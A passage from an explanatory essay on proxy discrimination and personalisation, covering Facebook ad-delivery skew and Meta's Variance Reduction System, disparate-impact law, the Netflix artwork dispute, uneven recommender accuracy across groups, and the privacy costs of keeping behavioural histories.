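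Facebook can also skew a balanced audience when it decides who in it will see a particular ad. When the researchers advertised to the audience based on random Americans, an ad for supermarket jobs went mostly to women (72%) and an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence went mostly to men (66%). They attribute the skew to Facebook's predictions of which people will find an ad relevant.

### The 2022 settlement

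In June 2022, the US government sued Facebook's owner, Meta, over housing ads and settled the case the same day. Meta had to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and reduce group differences in who saw them (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*). It also paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, but denied wrongdoing (Reuters, 2022).

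The government alleged that Meta's algorithms directly used protected characteristics such as race and sex. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether this was true, or whether learning from behaviour correlated with those characteristics would also have been illegal.

Meta's replacement, the Variance Reduction System, compares the people who see a housing ad with the people who could have seen it. If men make up 50% of the possible audience, weighted by how many ads each person usually sees, but account for 40% of the ad's views, the gap is 10 percentage points. The system then adjusts its bids to show the ad to particular users.

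The part that changes the bids receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the gap, but not the user's race or gender. It therefore presumably relies on correlations like those that can cause the skew. Meta still needs group data to measure the gap, so it uses the gender that users report and estimates their race from their surname and postcode.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical ads, one with Meta's system for reducing discrimination and one without. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the gap between the ad's audience and Meta's target was above 10 points without the system and below 10 with it. The researchers had to estimate that target from the average of the ads that used the system, which may make those ads look closer to the target than they were.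 The raw figures still show a large change. An ad for a hair product went to an audience that was 60% to 65% Black without the system and 43% to 44% Black with it.

Ads that used Meta's system reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12.02% more. In four of six tests with the hair product, fewer people from both groups being compared saw the ad. The researchers also tested splitting an ad's budget, which reached more people from every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did.

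Meta also uses the system voluntarily for job and credit ads. When the researchers labelled the hair ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was still 55% to 60% Black, so the voluntary version seems much weaker. The housing rules have gaps too, because they count views instead of people. An ad that 100 men each saw once and one woman saw 100 times would count as perfectly balanced.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

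US law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected characteristic) from disparate impact (a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group). The government accused Meta of both. EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral-looking rule that particularly disadvantages people of one ethnic origin is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

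Removing demographic inputs mainly addresses direct discrimination. In 2019, the US housing department proposed a rule that would also have made this a partial defence against claims of disparate impact. A company could have defended an algorithm by showing that it predicted something useful and that none of its main inputs was a close substitute for a protected characteristic. Sapiezynski and colleagues argue that this approach is flawed because a combination of inputs can reveal a person's group even if each input reveals little by itself.

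In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but the order did not change the Fair Housing Act.

These laws matter most for housing, jobs and credit. They are unlikely to stop a chatbot from giving one group shorter answers, but they could matter if it steers people towards particular neighbourhoods or loans.

### The dispute over Netflix artwork

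People may object to a proxy even when it doesn't affect their access to housing or work. In October 2018, Black viewers complained that Netflix was advertising films to them with pictures of minor Black characters. Axios' *The pitfalls of online personalization* (2018) gives the example of *Like Father*, which stars two White actors, Kristen Bell and Kelsey Grammer. One user saw it advertised with a picture of two Black supporting actors, Leonard Ouzts and Blaire Brooks.

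Netflix replied that it did not ask members for their race, gender or ethnicity and so could not use them to personalise artwork. It said it used only viewing history.

Both sides could have been right. If someone often picks films whose artwork shows Black actors, a system that learns from those choices may show them more such artwork. Black viewers might then see it more often even though Netflix had no record of their race, and without anyone there having to plan it. In 2017, the design website It's Nice That quoted the company as saying that it did not write such rules by hand but used the data to determine which signals to use.

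The screenshots don't prove that this happened, since Netflix regularly changed its artwork and viewers posted only the examples they noticed. A proper test would compare the artwork shown to Black and White viewers, first overall and then among those with similar viewing histories. If the difference disappeared in the second comparison, viewing history would be the likely explanation.

Part of the complaint would remain even if race had nothing to do with it, because the picture gave a false impression of who was in the film and could mislead anyone who wanted a story about Black characters.

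### Who gets worse predictions

History-based systems can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues compared recommendations for users of different ages and genders in two datasets in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (2018). They found that accuracy differed between groups, but the smaller groups did not always get the worse recommendations.

A later replication, *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021), found that recommendations were less useful for women and older people. The best predictors of accuracy were how much a person used the service and how popular their tastes were. Standard datasets also contain much less data on some groups. Ungruh (2025) reports that only 28% of users in a widely used MovieLens dataset are women and 4% are under 18. In a large music dataset, the figures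 are 31% and 8%.

Some of the measured difference may come from the tests. Researchers usually count a recommendation as correct only if the person went on to choose that item, so suggesting an obscure film that someone would have loved but never came across counts as a mistake. This is less likely to happen with people who have popular tastes.

But people with unusual tastes also get worse predictions for a real reason. A sensible system starts from the average and shifts towards the person's own ratings as they accumulate. In the earlier example, the person's own ratings had a weight of 20% after one rating, 50% after four and 80% after 16. Suppose people rate musicals at 5 out of 10 on average. The table shows the average prediction for someone whose real taste is 6 and someone whose real taste is 9.

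| Past ratings | Prediction for a person at 6 | Prediction for a person at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| 16 | 5.8 | 8.2 |

After four ratings, the system's prediction is half a point too low for the first person and two points too low for the second. Relying on the average keeps the total error across all users low, but most of that error falls on people far from the average. Predictions are also less accurate for people with short histories for the same reason, so they are worst for someone with unusual tastes who rarely uses the service.

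Demographics could help some of these people. If the second person's group rates musicals 7 on average, starting from that average would cut the initial error from four points to two. But for a member of the same group whose true rating is 5, the first prediction would go from exactly right to two points too high.

A long history does not fully solve the problem for people with unusual tastes, because most recommenders also learn from other users. If few others like the films a person likes, the system has little evidence about what those films have in common. The personalised chatbot in PRISM-X had a similar limit, because a rare taste might not fit any of its ten shared components well.

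Training one chatbot on everyone's preferences can also favour the largest group. In PRISM, the models that White participants chose suited other people less well. A chatbot trained mostly on White users' choices could have the same problem, and personalisation based on each user's history would then have to correct it.

### The case for judging people as individuals

Someone may object to being judged by what other people of their race or age tend to do, even when group data improves predictions.

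In the example of short and long answers, two thirds of each group are typical members, who usually choose what the group prefers, and one third are atypical. The table shows accuracy separately for typical and atypical members.

| Information used | Typical members | Atypical members | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| One past choice | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Three past choices | 73.8% | 73.8% | 73.8% |

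Using one past choice instead of group data to predict what people want improves overall accuracy by only eight percentage points, but it more than triples accuracy for atypical group members. Predictions for typical members get worse. Average accuracy therefore doesn't show one benefit of using history, which is that nobody gets mostly wrong predictions just for being unlike their group.

One reply is that predictions from history also treat people as members of groups. A recommender suggests a thriller to Ana because people who rated other films as she did also liked it. They are a group too, even though they have no name and have never met. In the Facebook study, liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence. A company that offered someone a job for that reason would be judging them by the group of people who like curly fries rather than as an individual.

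History has some advantages over demographics in this respect. It reflects what a person did, can separate people of the same age and gender, and changes when their behaviour changes. But people can correct a false impression only if they know which behaviour caused it, and few would guess the right one.

Mistakes based on race or gender may also do more harm than mistakes based on film tastes. Many employers, lenders and landlords may make the same assumption about women or Black people, so the disadvantages add up. If a film website misjudges someone for liking thrillers, a bank is unlikely to do the same. But if behavioural history acts as a proxy for race, mistakes based on it can add up in the same way.

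Some people also want services to take account of their group. Axios reports that organisations serving LGBT people found their advertising much less effective after Facebook removed the option to target people interested in same-sex relationships.

### The privacy cost of keeping histories

A system that uses age and gender needs to store two facts about each user. A behavioural history can reveal those facts and many others that the user never meant to share. Kosinski and colleagues mention a large US retailer that used customers' purchases to predict who was pregnant and sent them offers. Such offers could reveal a pregnancy to the customer's family.

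Keeping a trait off a profile gives limited protection. Once enough volunteers have shared both their Likes and their religion, a model can learn the link and infer the religion of people who have shared only their Likes, without their consent and possibly without their knowledge.

A shorter history would not remove the risk either. Kosinski and colleagues took 500 people with at least 300 Likes each and varied how many of those Likes they gave the model. Even one random Like predicted gender, age and personality better than chance, and each additional Like helped less than the one before. Deleting half of a long record may therefore leave most of these traits predictable.

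Many companies could keep much less data than they collect. In the digital-twin study of purchases, seven relevant answers predicted people's choices better than several hundred mixed ones, although the researchers needed some full histories to find out which answers mattered. A company could learn this from a small group of consenting users and ask everyone else only for those answers.

Stored data can also cause trouble long after a company collects it. In the 2010s, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent. In November 2025, Meta agreed to pay $190 million to settle a related lawsuit, as Konnath (2025) reported in *Meta Will Pay $190M, Change Policies To End $8B Privacy Suit*. Less than a year later, it agreed to pay $25 billion over claims that its privacy policy had deceived users, according to The A.V. Club's *Meta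 settles multi-billion-dollar lawsuit for harming, deceiving users* (2026).
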